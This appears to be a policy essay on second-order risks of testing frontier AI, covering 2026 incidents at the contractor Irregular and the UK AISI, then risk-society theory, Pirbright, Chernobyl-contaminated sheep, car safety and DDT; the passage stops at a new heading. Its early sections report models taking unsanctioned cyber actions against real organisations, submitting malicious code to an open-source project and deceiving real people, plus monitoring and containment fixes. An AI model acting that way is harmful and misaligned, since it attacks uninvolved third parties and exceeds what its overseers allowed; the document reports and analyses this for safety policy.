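Irregular has roughly 45 employees and about 80 million dollars of venture capital, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models*. Its customers include OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, all of which have reported break-ins during its tests. OpenAI's case is separate from the Hugging Face attack. Meta disclosed its case in early August. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

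Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the three July incidents involved three different scenarios. Most likely, the scenario with the unlucky company name affected several developers' models, while unintended internet access affected other scenarios too. Irregular did not give the total number of incidents, and security experts criticised this omission in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

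Irregular was therefore a common point of failure for four of the largest developers. Not all testing depended on it, since the developers also ran their own tests and gave models to government institutes. The developers could also have caught the problem themselves, but Anthropic admits that it monitored only some high-risk tests as they ran and otherwise reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

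Four contractors would not necessarily have been safer than one. Suppose each contractor has a 5 per cent chance each year of making a serious error that affects all its customers. If four developers each hire a different contractor, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer has an accident is about 19 per cent, but there is almost no chance that all four do. If they share a contractor, the chance of any accident falls to 5 per cent, but an accident then affects all four. The average number of developers affected is 0.2 a year in both cases. A shared contractor could lower that average if it is more careful than the firms it replaces, and one repair fixes the problem for all its customers.

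Accidents are larger when developers share a contractor. Irregular reports that models from different developers attacked the same real domain, so one company suffered repeatedly. Four separate contractors would probably not have invented the same company name. A large accident can also interrupt testing for all of the contractor's customers at once.

The shared contractor also made the evidence harder to interpret. For weeks the public saw what looked like independent cases of developers losing control of their models. Constantin points out that they were largely one supplier's problem, so regulators can learn less about the models from them than from four unrelated failures. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After further experiments, it concluded that the open connection was still a necessary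 cause, but that the models had also been reckless and too ready to dismiss signs that their targets were real.

Irregular told the affected developers in late July. The developers made separate public disclosures over the following seven weeks, and Irregular delayed its own report until these customers had finished. A private contractor owes its customers confidentiality, but other companies might have wanted to check their networks sooner. If governments come to rely on such firms, they could require the first notice to go to everyone who might be affected.

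### The UK institute's 122 runs

In the same month, models being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had given models from several developers a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

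The most serious attempt targeted an open-source software project, whose maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It admits that several attempts nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance stopped them, with no reliable technical barrier as a backup.

On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. They later contacted those affected, including GitHub, which hosted the software project. AISI published its account on 4 August. It now requires a positive reason for giving a test internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. It is also adding checks that each task is solvable, because some models had received faulty instructions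 that made their task look impossible by legitimate means.

One in twelve of AISI's runs went wrong, whereas Irregular reports a rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI was reporting on a single difficult challenge with open internet access, and Irregular on many simulations in which contact with the internet was mostly accidental, so the difference in rates doesn't show that AISI was more careless.

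The timing is more troubling for AISI, whose problems began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI published its warning. AISI writes that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A central evaluation body receives the strongest models from many developers, so an outdated assumption there can affect all of them. This was also a second-order risk in the strict sense, because a government test meant to protect the public endangered the people the models targeted.

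### The halt in testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. By 31 August it had restarted its own tests and those run by outside partners, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). External tests of unreleased models stopped for at most 39 days. Anthropic also paused some risky training for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk exercises were still on hold until they could be manually reviewed or better monitored.

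AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut its staff's access to the most capable models. It has since resumed this kind of work, at least in simulation. On 28 September it published results on how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempts similar attacks in a simulated setting, and on 1 October it described a more secure environment for dangerous tests.

An accident during testing therefore led to less testing, which creates a second-order risk that a model will reach users with a flaw the missing tests would have caught. There is no sign that this happened, and Anthropic's account of the pause named no model released without the usual tests. A developer can hold back a model until testing resumes, though it may lose business to competitors.

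A similar halt would do more damage under a licensing system with only one tester, because it would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. The American AI Security Act would limit the delay by giving the NSA 30 days to review a model, with the option to extend. If a halt lasted 39 days and the NSA did not extend the review, developers could release models that the agency had not tested.

When outside partners test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to cut the models off from the internet by default, check before each test that the block works, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and watch it continuously. These precautions should make accidents rarer, but they could also make the results less reliable. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Without it, a model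 might look harmless in a test but prove dangerous outside it, and customers who trusted the result would be falsely reassured. Anthropic allows exceptions if the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

### Outside checks on the testers

METR has become the usual choice for investigating these accidents. After its work for OpenAI, it agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. AISI, the British government's tester, also plans to bring it in. METR has relevant experience, and nobody has shown that its work on the accidents was wrong. But if all three organisations share one small investigator, much as developers shared Irregular, a blind spot in METR's methods could affect all three investigations.

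The companies also control much of what METR can see or publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic cut it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their own development. Both concerns are reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot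 examine.

In a 12 September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, independent outsiders who would work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. McCandlish says METR's November assessment began well before this commitment and is separate from it, so the assessment is not a trial of the new arrangement.

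An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have noticed the warning signs in May and pressed someone to act on them. The value of the promise depends on whether evaluators can choose what to examine, publish unfavourable findings and keep their access afterwards. They would also need access to sensitive systems, and an intruder could steal that access.

### Pirbright, 2007

An older British accident also raised the question of who oversees the overseer. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out in Surrey a few miles from the laboratories at Pirbright. The virus was an old strain used in laboratories for research and vaccines. The publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and a private vaccine maker, Merial, both worked with it at the site. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from worn drains into the soil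 and that vehicles had then carried it away. The outbreak reached eight farms.

The environment and farming ministry, Defra, licensed and inspected the site, but it also paid for work at the institute. Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations for the government later that year, regarded this as a conflict of interest. He recommended transferring the job to the Health and Safety Executive, which already regulated laboratories that handled human diseases, and the government did so. Iain Anderson's broader 2008 review of the outbreak found that standards at the institute had slipped over several years. The organisations involved had known about the drains for years but had not agreed on who should pay for new ones. If Defra had insisted on the repair, it might have had to pay part of the bill.

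AISI's position is partly similar, because it belongs to a government department that wants it to test the strongest models, and no separate regulator licenses its tests. AISI itself decided that open internet access was safe enough. Its quick public report and planned outside review are good signs, but both were voluntary. Callaghan's remedy would mean giving a body with no stake in the test results the power to inspect AISI's test environments and stop an unsafe test.

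The government's work added more risk in the Pirbright case than in the Mythos 5 case. Without the laboratories at Pirbright, that old strain would almost certainly not have infected cattle in Surrey in 2007. Mythos 5 would have existed without AISI, and Anthropic's own partners were already using it. Even after Pirbright, the government did not conclude that the country should stop studying foot-and-mouth disease, because it still needed a laboratory that could diagnose it.

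### Whether the tests did more good than harm

AISI replies that it exists to uncover this sort of behaviour before more capable models are widely available. This argument has considerable merit. AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people in this way, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the problem was. Anthropic has since built tests based on the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Selected partners also receive Mythos 5 without its cyber filters, so its recklessness is a danger outside tests too.

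Government testers have found other problems without harming anyone, as far as is publicly known. In an earlier post, Anthropic wrote that the American and British institutes it worked with had "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic has a reason to be polite because it depends on the goodwill of both governments, but it also knows better than most what the testers found.

This reply is less convincing for the accidents. The companies whose data the models took had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Anthropic calculates that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, so the version on public sale would probably not have done the same damage. The later tests also show that simulations can reveal much of this behaviour. However, a model may behave differently when its surroundings look artificial, so Anthropic is cautious about its own results.

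To weigh the harm from these tests against their benefit, one would need to know how many tests each organisation ran with internet access, how many went wrong, and what the victims lost. Irregular has given a rate but no total. Anthropic's first search found about one bad run in 23,500, but developers run thousands of simulations for each new model, so even a low rate can produce incidents. To measure the benefit, one would need a record of the dangerous flaws that outside testers found before release, and of how many of those the developer had missed.

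The most useful comparison would be with the partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber filters for ordinary defensive work. If the model attacks outsiders about as often in that work as it did in the tests, the tests were an early warning of a harm that would have happened anyway. If it almost never does, most of the danger seen in the tests came from the testing itself.

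## Risk-society theory and its critics

AISI ran its July 2026 tests to protect the public, but they put some members of the public in danger. Sociologists were writing about reversals of this kind long before anyone tested an AI model. The best-known account is *Risk Society*, by the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992). The book first came out in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, though Beck had conceived it a few years earlier, according to Lübken, Gallini and colleagues (2011) in *Revisiting Risk Society*.

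### Beck's argument

Beck distinguishes modern dangers from earlier ones by their origin and reach. Medieval cities stank because they lacked sewers, whereas the pesticide residues and radioactive waste that worried West Germans in the 1980s were by-products of industrial abundance. When Columbus sailed west, he mainly endangered himself and his crew, but a reactor accident can harm people in other countries and people not yet born.

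The victims usually cannot perceive these dangers for themselves. The opening chapter of Beck's (1986) book, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, describes a woman in a Munich suburb nursing her three-month-old son. She cannot see or taste pesticide in her milk, and even a chemist who finds it needs a further theory to connect it with particular farms and factories. She therefore depends on the theories, experiments and measuring instruments that Beck calls the "sensory organs" of science.

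Beck then argues that the institutions people rely on to detect dangers also help to produce them. Authorities license toxic chemicals with scientists' support. Scientists also protect their reputations by insisting on strict proof of cause and effect. That standard is good laboratory practice, but it can be disastrous for people who are already ill. If nobody can prove which of many chimneys caused a child's cough, no factory has to change anything. Beck contrasts this with Japan, where judges made companies pay on the basis of a statistical link between pollution and disease.

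The last step in Beck's argument concerns blame. Farmers contaminate the soil with fertiliser, but they say European farm policy forces them to overproduce. Chemical companies sell what the law allows, officials allow what scientists call harmless, and the scientists do not farm the land themselves. Everyone contributes to the damage, but nobody is responsible for it. Beck calls this "organised irresponsibility", and he discussed how to fight it in a later book, published in 1988.

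Much of risk-society theory fits AI oversight. A hospital cannot tell by looking at a model whether the model could break into its network, so it has to trust whoever tested the model. It can also be unclear which organisation is responsible for a safeguard, as it was with Anthropic and Irregular over the internet connection and at Pirbright over the drains.

The claim that regulators help to produce danger needs a narrower reading, though. A licence for a toxic chemical creates a second-order risk only if it leads people to use more of the chemical or handle it less carefully. Beck seldom distinguishes creating risk in this way from failing to prevent harm. His thesis is also hard to refute, because he treats official denial of a danger as a reason to expect the danger to grow.

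Beck is more careful about science than his polemics suggest. He admits that critics of industry need scientific evidence too, since a danger that no scientist recognises gets no legal or medical attention. He also warns that attacks on science can backfire, because if every finding is doubtful, a company can dismiss the findings against it.

### Acceptable levels of toxins

Beck's fiercest attack is on the "acceptable level", the official maximum for a toxic substance in food, air or water. He objects partly on moral grounds, arguing that a government that sets a maximum lets companies poison people up to that amount, which soon stops counting as poison. He would start from the rule that nobody may poison anybody. But he concedes that limits may prevent the worst, and a regulator has to compare a limit with what would happen without one. A limit of zero is not always sensible either, since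 many useful substances, including some vitamins, are toxic in large amounts.

Beck's practical objections are stronger. Officials can set limits only for substances on their list, and people may take a substance's absence from the list as a sign that it is harmless. Beck writes that the German decree on maximum amounts left out whole families of toxins because they were not legally pesticides. An American government council had warned of more than four million chemical compounds, most of them poorly understood. Assessing a new one usually took three or four years, during which companies could sell it freely.

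Setting a separate limit for each substance also doesn't account for the effect of taking in several at once. Suppose that ten chemicals damage the liver in the same way and that a person's exposure to each is 30 per cent of its limit. Exposure to each chemical is within its limit, but the combined exposure is equivalent to three times the limit for one of them. Some chemicals may also make each other more harmful, as some medicines do. Beck compares the system to a gang of poisoners who ask a judge to acquit them because each gave the victim less than the permitted dose.

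The limits rest partly on animal experiments, whose results can differ enormously between species. Beck's example is TCDD, the dioxin that contaminated the Italian town of Seveso. Guinea pigs are 10 to 20 times more sensitive to it than mice and 3,000 to 5,000 times more sensitive than hamsters, so it is unclear how much a human can tolerate. Regulators allow for this by dividing the animal result by a safety factor. Beck regards the factor as little better than a guess, although a cautious guess can still protect people.

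In Beck's view, the real experiment begins when the substance goes on sale, because that is when people start to absorb it. Part of his complaint is that nobody systematically records what happens to them. Anyone who falls ill has to prove that this particular toxin was the cause, and the manufacturer can answer that it complied with the limit.

One of his own examples shows that some of these faults can be repaired. German parents whose children suffered from pseudo-croup, an inflammation that makes breathing difficult, found studies linking it to short-term sulphur dioxide levels of 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air, half the level German rules allowed. They also found that officials had averaged readings from polluted and leafy districts, and replied that their children "are not getting sick from the average value". A stricter limit and separate local readings would have met both objections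 without abandoning limits.

Official tests of AI models have similar weaknesses. The NSA's tests cover only hacking, much as the German decree covered only toxins that were legally pesticides. A tester who examines models one at a time might also miss what two of them could do together, for example if one is good at choosing victims and the other at writing the code to attack them. A regulator could respond by testing more widely, or by recording harm after release, as Beck wanted for chemicals.

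### Manufactured risk and officials' reputations

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens shared much of Beck's outlook and gave the basic distinction simpler names. External risks, such as earthquakes, come from outside human society, while manufactured risks come from human activity, including efforts to make life safer. Giddens was more optimistic than Beck. He thought that people who create a risk can assess it and change their plans in time, and that an innovative economy needs a good deal of risk-taking.

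Frontier models and the tests run on them both involve manufactured risks, so the term does not help anyone choose between them. It does rule out treating the present situation as a natural baseline. A government that decides not to test models has also chosen who will be exposed to which risks.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that officials and professionals increasingly manage a second kind of risk, the risk to their own reputation. An official who expects blame has reason to document every step, follow the standard procedure and avoid frank personal opinions. These habits protect the official if something goes wrong, but they do not necessarily make that less likely.

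An official who approves a model that later helps with a cyberattack can expect headlines, but if the official delays a model that would have prevented an attack, the victims will probably never know. Power's argument implies that such officials will be too cautious about approvals and rely too heavily on paperwork. Fear of blame might also lead them to hide their own accidents, but AISI published an account of its accident a week after its security team noticed it. Officials who expect the truth to come out anyway can protect their reputations by being candid, so the incentive to avoid blame does not by itself determine how an agency will behave.

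### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was as sceptical of central experts as Beck was, but for different reasons. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he compared two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, usually through a central authority. Resilience means being able to cope with dangers nobody predicted and learn from them.

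Wildavsky thought governments relied far too much on anticipation. Experts can imagine many dangers, most of which will never occur, and money spent preventing those can't be spent on the ones that do. The same activity can also increase risk in one way and reduce it in another. Jogging, for example, slightly raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the rest of the week. If nobody may try anything new until it has been proved safe, society loses the safety improvements that people would have discovered by trying.

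He therefore preferred many small trials by different people, whose mistakes would be limited and instructive. In a hypothetical case, a new AI system has a flaw that seriously harms one user in 1,000. If the developer first releases it to 2,000 people, the flaw will harm two of them on average, and there is about an 86 per cent chance that it will harm at least one, giving the developer an opportunity to find the flaw. If the developer releases the system to 10 million people at once, the flaw will harm about 10,000 of them before anyone can react.

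The example assumes that the early harm is small and that somebody notices it. A flaw that first appears in a catastrophe gives no useful warning, and neither does harm that takes 20 years to appear. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where experts could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. The hard cases are disasters that would be enormous but whose form and likelihood experts can't predict. Supporters of AI licensing worry most about these cases.

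Wildavsky and Beck both think that experts overrate their ability to foresee consequences, and both are wary of attempts at complete control. Beck writes that even trying to build a perfect safety system would mean "some kind of dictatorship in everyday life". His work is therefore awkward to cite in support of having one central authority supervise an industry.

Wildavsky and Beck disagree about growth and about who should bear the uncertainty. Wildavsky considers wealth a major source of safety because richer societies have better hospitals, sturdier buildings and more spare resources in an emergency. Beck argues that experts overlook dangers mainly because of the pursuit of productivity. He wants prevention to begin when engineers choose a technology, because a nuclear mistake discovered through trial and error may already have done irreversible damage.

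Their positions are closer on what to do after release. Beck complains that society has become a laboratory in which nobody records the results, and trial and error needs those results too. Both arguments support a duty to report accidents, like the one Lori Trahan wants to expand in her version of the FRONTIER Act. The limited release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 trusted partners also resembles a small trial, though partners chosen for their expertise may not run into the problems that ordinary users would.

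### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

A few months after Beck's book appeared, British officials confidently gave sheep farmers mistaken advice about invisible radioactive contamination. Rain had carried caesium from Chernobyl on to the uplands in early May 1986, and scientists and ministers at first dismissed its effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including part of Cumbria in north-west England. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne used interviews with Cumbrian farmers to explain why many of them stopped believing the experts.

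The scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government extended it indefinitely in a smaller area. About 500 Cumbrian farms were under restriction at first, and 150 still were three months later.

The forecast failed because scientists wrongly assumed that caesium would behave in the Cumbrian hills as it did in the alkaline clay they had studied, where it binds to the soil and plants cannot take it up. They therefore expected lambs to eat contaminated grass only once and the danger to pass soon. The hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots kept drawing it into the grass that the sheep ate, and contamination stayed high. The scientists took about two years to work this out.

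The farmers did not know about caesium chemistry, so they could not have corrected this mistake. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government, but that the physicists who dominated the official advisory bodies ignored them. Wynne was still investigating this claim when he wrote. If it is true, the government already had access to the missing knowledge of the soil, and consulting more kinds of scientist might have been enough to avoid the mistake.

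The experts ignored the farmers on matters the farmers understood better. They advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the animals' caesium levels fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that absorbs caesium, on fenced plots and compared the sheep inside. Farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the experiments for the reason the farmers had given.

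Farmers who had waited for the promised fall in contamination no longer qualified for compensation because they had not sold their sheep in time. Another farmer recalled that 13 or 14 of his sheep failed a radiation test, and that the official retested them and got the number down to three. The retest may have been sensible, since jumping sheep are hard to measure, but it made the farmer doubt official figures.

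Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site where a reactor had burned in 1957. Scientists insisted that the isotopes proved it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of it did, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been right to doubt the experts' certainty, though the admission did not confirm every local theory about Sellafield.

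Wynne concludes that people judge scientific advice partly by how the people giving it have treated them. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by Collins and Evans, draws a more limited lesson from his study. They argue that the farmers deserved a hearing because they were experts on hill sheep, even without certificates, and that this reason does not automatically extend to the general public. On this view, technical decisions sometimes need more public involvement and sometimes less. For AI, the closest equivalent to the farmers might be a hospital's network engineers, who know which systems they can shut down for repairs and which they cannot shut down without endangering patients.

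The restrictions lasted almost 26 years. They originally covered 9,800 UK holdings with more than four million sheep, according to *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the Food Standards Agency's board. Wynne gives a lower figure of just over 4,000 farms. By March 2012 only 327 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria were still restricted. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last restrictions that June.

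Wearne thought the controls were useful in the first few years, when many sheep were heavily contaminated and a person could have eaten a lot of their meat. By 2012 they made almost no difference. Even people who ate unusually large amounts of the affected meat would receive an average dose below 0.09 millisieverts a year, compared with a usual reference level of 1 millisievert. Monitoring and payments to farmers still cost the public about £655,000 a year.

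Farmers could not send a sheep for slaughter if its meat measured above 1,000 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram. Wearne stressed that this level "is not a safety limit", because nobody would come to harm from an occasional meal above it. Yet some farmers, mostly Welsh, opposed ending the controls because they feared that consumers would think any meat above the limit was dangerous and stop buying Welsh lamb. Beck had worried about the opposite mistake, that people would regard everything below an official limit as harmless.

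Most of the documented harm to farmers was lost income and extra work, an ordinary burden of the ban. Distrust could create a second-order risk if farmers later ignored a correct warning, but Wynne's interviews do not show that this hurt anyone. Critics have also questioned how much can be learned from such interviews. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book of local studies modelled on Wynne's, called the results "consistent and hardly surprising", since people mostly found the science difficult and distrusted the experts.

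### Stock arguments against reform

Stories like the one from Cumbria are easy to remember and easy to use against any new rule. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman traced the history of conservative arguments against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state, and found that opponents of each reform kept returning to a few claims. "Perversity" is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, "jeopardy" that it will endanger some earlier achievement, and "futility" that it will change nothing.

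Critics of the June licence order on Anthropic's models used all three types of argument. They predicted that the order would help Chinese laboratories (perversity) and that developers would stop cooperating with voluntary tests (jeopardy). Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws (futility).

Hirschman also noticed that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile, because a reform that changes nothing cannot make matters much worse. Zack Korman criticised the June open letter on much the same grounds.

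A familiar argument can still be right. Hirschman did not deny that reforms sometimes backfire, and he found similar stock arguments among progressives, who tend to claim that delaying a reform will lead to disaster. His work is a reason to ask for evidence when people make such predictions too readily.

In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz described a different bias. They argued that courts, officials and academics had begun to count the countervailing risks of regulation while neglecting its unplanned benefits. For example, a power station that burns less coal to cut carbon dioxide also emits less soot. An analyst who looks only for unplanned harm will underestimate how well rules perform and recommend too few of them.

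This criticism applies to Sovacool's collection of examples. It also bears on the testing accidents of 2026. Anyone who counts the stolen data should also count whatever harm the resulting new tests prevent. Rascoff and Revesz show that an analyst has to look for side benefits and side effects with the same effort, but they do not show that the benefits are usually larger.

### Car safety and the size of an offset

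Car safety is one of the few areas where a well-known claim about side effects can be checked against good data. In the 1960s the United States began to require equipment such as seat belts and padded dashboards in new cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would respond by taking more risks, because a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down.

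Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the new rules, then compared that prediction with the actual number of deaths. He concluded that the offset was practically complete, so the rules had not reduced total road deaths. Some of his figures suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were dying. That would be a risk transfer, one of the four types described earlier.

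The result depends heavily on the prediction. Road deaths also change with speed limits, alcohol, the age of drivers and the quality of roads, and a small error in the forecast could hide a real benefit or make one appear where none existed. Later researchers could make a better comparison, between states that required people to wear seat belts and states that did not yet do so, because American states began to introduce these laws at different times from the mid-1980s.

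In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested whether wearing seat belts makes drivers more reckless. People may buckle up more where roads are dangerous, which could make belts look less effective than they are, so Cohen and Einav concentrated on changes in belt use that the laws had caused. They also looked separately at deaths among people outside cars. Belts do not protect pedestrians, so if belted drivers were more reckless, more pedestrians should have died.

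They found that seat belts reduced total road deaths, with no significant evidence that belted drivers were more careless. The benefit was clearly smaller than the government's estimate, but that is not in itself a sign of reckless driving, since an official estimate can be too high for other reasons.

Cohen and Einav studied laws on wearing seat belts, while Peltzman studied rules on safety equipment in cars, so their paper does not exactly replicate his. A finding of no significant effect also does not rule out a small one. Suppose belts would save 1,000 lives a year if nobody drove differently. If faster driving killed 100 more people, the offset would be 10 per cent and the laws would still save a net 900 lives. Peltzman's strongest conclusion requires an offset of 100 per cent, and the seat-belt evidence counts against one that large.

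False assurance about AI would work much like the offset Peltzman proposed, with an official approval in place of the seat belt. To measure it, researchers would need to know which systems hospitals connected to a model before and after it was approved, and how often each arrangement led to harm. The effect would be easier to measure if approvals reached some hospitals earlier than others, as seat-belt laws did with states. Nobody has yet published such a comparison.

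So far, risk-society theory can suggest where to look for second-order risks but not how large they are. Beck's work points to dangers that a test leaves out and to gaps in responsibility between organisations. Power's points to the errors officials expect to be blamed for, and Wynne's to people whose practical knowledge experts have ignored. But Beck's description would fit an agency that caused one accident in a century as well as one that caused an accident every month, and those two agencies call for very different decisions.

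### The "policy baggage" of AI law

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski applied some of these criticisms to legislation. She examined the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, the European data protection regulation, two US bills, one federal and one state, and voluntary guidance from an American standards agency. All of them treated harm from AI as a risk to assess and reduce. She argued that lawmakers who borrow this approach from fields such as chemical regulation also import its known problems, which she calls "policy baggage".

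Regulators tend to assume that a technology will be used and that their job is to repair it. They may spend years making a system fairer without asking whether anyone should use it for its intended purpose. Kaminski thinks this tendency is weaker where regulators can issue bans or licences. None of the laws she studied created a true licensing system, so her criticism of them partly supports giving regulators more power to refuse permission.

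Regulators also work best with harms they can count, such as crashes and wrong doses of medicine. A loss of dignity or privacy is often harder to count. Risk analysis tends to use averages, and the average person in older studies was usually an adult white man. A rule can therefore look successful overall while failing people who differ from the average, as the parents of German children with pseudo-croup complained.

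Kaminski is especially concerned about political choices that look like technical ones. To set safe doses for people from animal studies, regulators divided the dose that did not harm the animals by 100. That number partly reflected how cautious the regulators wanted to be, although it looked scientific. Deciding which AI models are dangerous enough for government review involves a similar choice. Experts can measure how well a model attacks a network, but how much danger the public should accept is a political question, and under Executive Order 14409 the standard for review is classified.

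Injured people may get nothing from such a system, because a regulator can fine a company or withdraw its product without compensating anyone. Lawsuits compensate victims and show regulators harms that the original rules missed. None of the laws Kaminski examined protected AI companies from lawsuits, but she doubts that existing American law on injuries would cover many of the harms. Regulators could instead keep revising the rules in consultation with companies, though this gives companies more opportunities to steer them in their own favour.

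In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a Lawfare summary of her paper, Kaminski calls risk regulation a good fit for AI in many ways and asks lawmakers to add stronger tools to companies' assessments of their own systems. In the paper she mentions conditional licences, monitoring after release and emergency shutdowns. These would address some of Beck's complaints about unrecorded harm. They would also let officials make more decisions, and officials' mistakes would then affect more people.

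## Pesticide regulation and substitution

Part of what Kaminski calls the "policy baggage" of AI law comes from chemical regulation, where substitution is best documented for pesticides. When a government bans an insecticide, farmers usually buy a different one, so the ban's effect on safety depends a good deal on the replacement. Researchers can track the change after several well-known bans through sales figures, hospital records or farm surveys.

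### The 1972 decision on DDT

Nobody in the United States may sell a pesticide until the government has registered it for particular uses, so registration is a form of licensing. The manufacturer supplies safety studies and a label with instructions, and officials decide whether the benefits of each use justify its risks. The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides* describes the law as a compromise that accepts some risk but lets officials choose to avoid a risk even at an economic cost.

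In 1972, cancelling a pesticide's registration was slow because the manufacturer could demand a hearing or a scientific review and keep selling the product until it was over. Under a law passed that year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had to compensate manufacturers for stocks it took off the market. In *Banned* (2014), the historian Frederick Rowe Davis puts these payments at more than $60 million by 1988, and notes that some environmentalists thought the expense discouraged the agency from acting.

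American farmers had used DDT since the 1940s, and by 1970 they used most of it on cotton. DDT persists in soil and water for years, builds up in animals' fat, passes up the food chain and thins the eggshells of some birds. Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring* turned these effects into a national issue. On 14 June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, cancelled almost all remaining uses, although the hearing examiner had recommended keeping the essential ones. A federal appeals court upheld the order, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1973).

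Ruckelshaus (1972), in *Consolidated DDT Hearings*, considered DDT's damage to wildlife well established but called the possibility that it caused cancer in people remote and unquantifiable. He still counted the cancer risk against DDT because other insecticides could protect the same crops. The decision therefore rested heavily on substitutes, and where he found none, for some uses on onions, sweet peppers and stored sweet potatoes, he left growers a way to keep using DDT.

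For most other crops the main substitute was methyl parathion, an organophosphate insecticide. Organophosphates usually break down within days or weeks, so they do not build up in the food chain as DDT does. But they are chemically related to nerve gas. They block cholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to work properly, and a large enough dose causes convulsions and suffocation. Davis cites a comparison in which 5 milligrams of the closely related parathion per kilogram of body weight killed half the rats that swallowed it. People who mix and spray the chemical or work in treated fields are most at risk.

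Officials knew that replacing DDT could endanger people. The EPA hearing examiner had written that removing it suddenly "probably would force widespread resort to highly toxic replacements". Kenneth DuBois, a University of Chicago toxicologist who had studied how organophosphates poison people, thought DDT was safer for human health. Ruckelshaus himself cited four deaths that occurred when tobacco growers began using methyl parathion, and a Texas survey that suggested a marked rise in poisonings after organophosphates began to replace DDT and its relatives.

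He responded by postponing the ban until 31 December, so that government advisers could teach farmworkers to handle the substitutes before the next season. He expected DDT's harm to build up over many years, whereas a worker untrained in the substitutes could die in the first week of using them. He wrote of the balance between risks and benefits that "timing is a variable in that equation". It is unknown whether six months of training prevented many poisonings.

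George Gray and John Graham's chapter on pesticides in *Risk vs. Risk* uses DDT as an example of what can happen when regulators judge chemicals one at a time. In the book's terms, the result was a risk transformation, since acute poisoning among farmworkers replaced a danger to birds and perhaps to consumers. The criticism is a little hard on Ruckelshaus, who discussed methyl parathion at length. But he did underestimate the harm organophosphates would do to birds, which he thought growers could limit by using them prudently. Organophosphates went on to kill birds in large numbers, including perhaps 20,000 Swainson's hawks killed by monocrotophos in Argentina in 1996.

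### How much of the shift the ban caused

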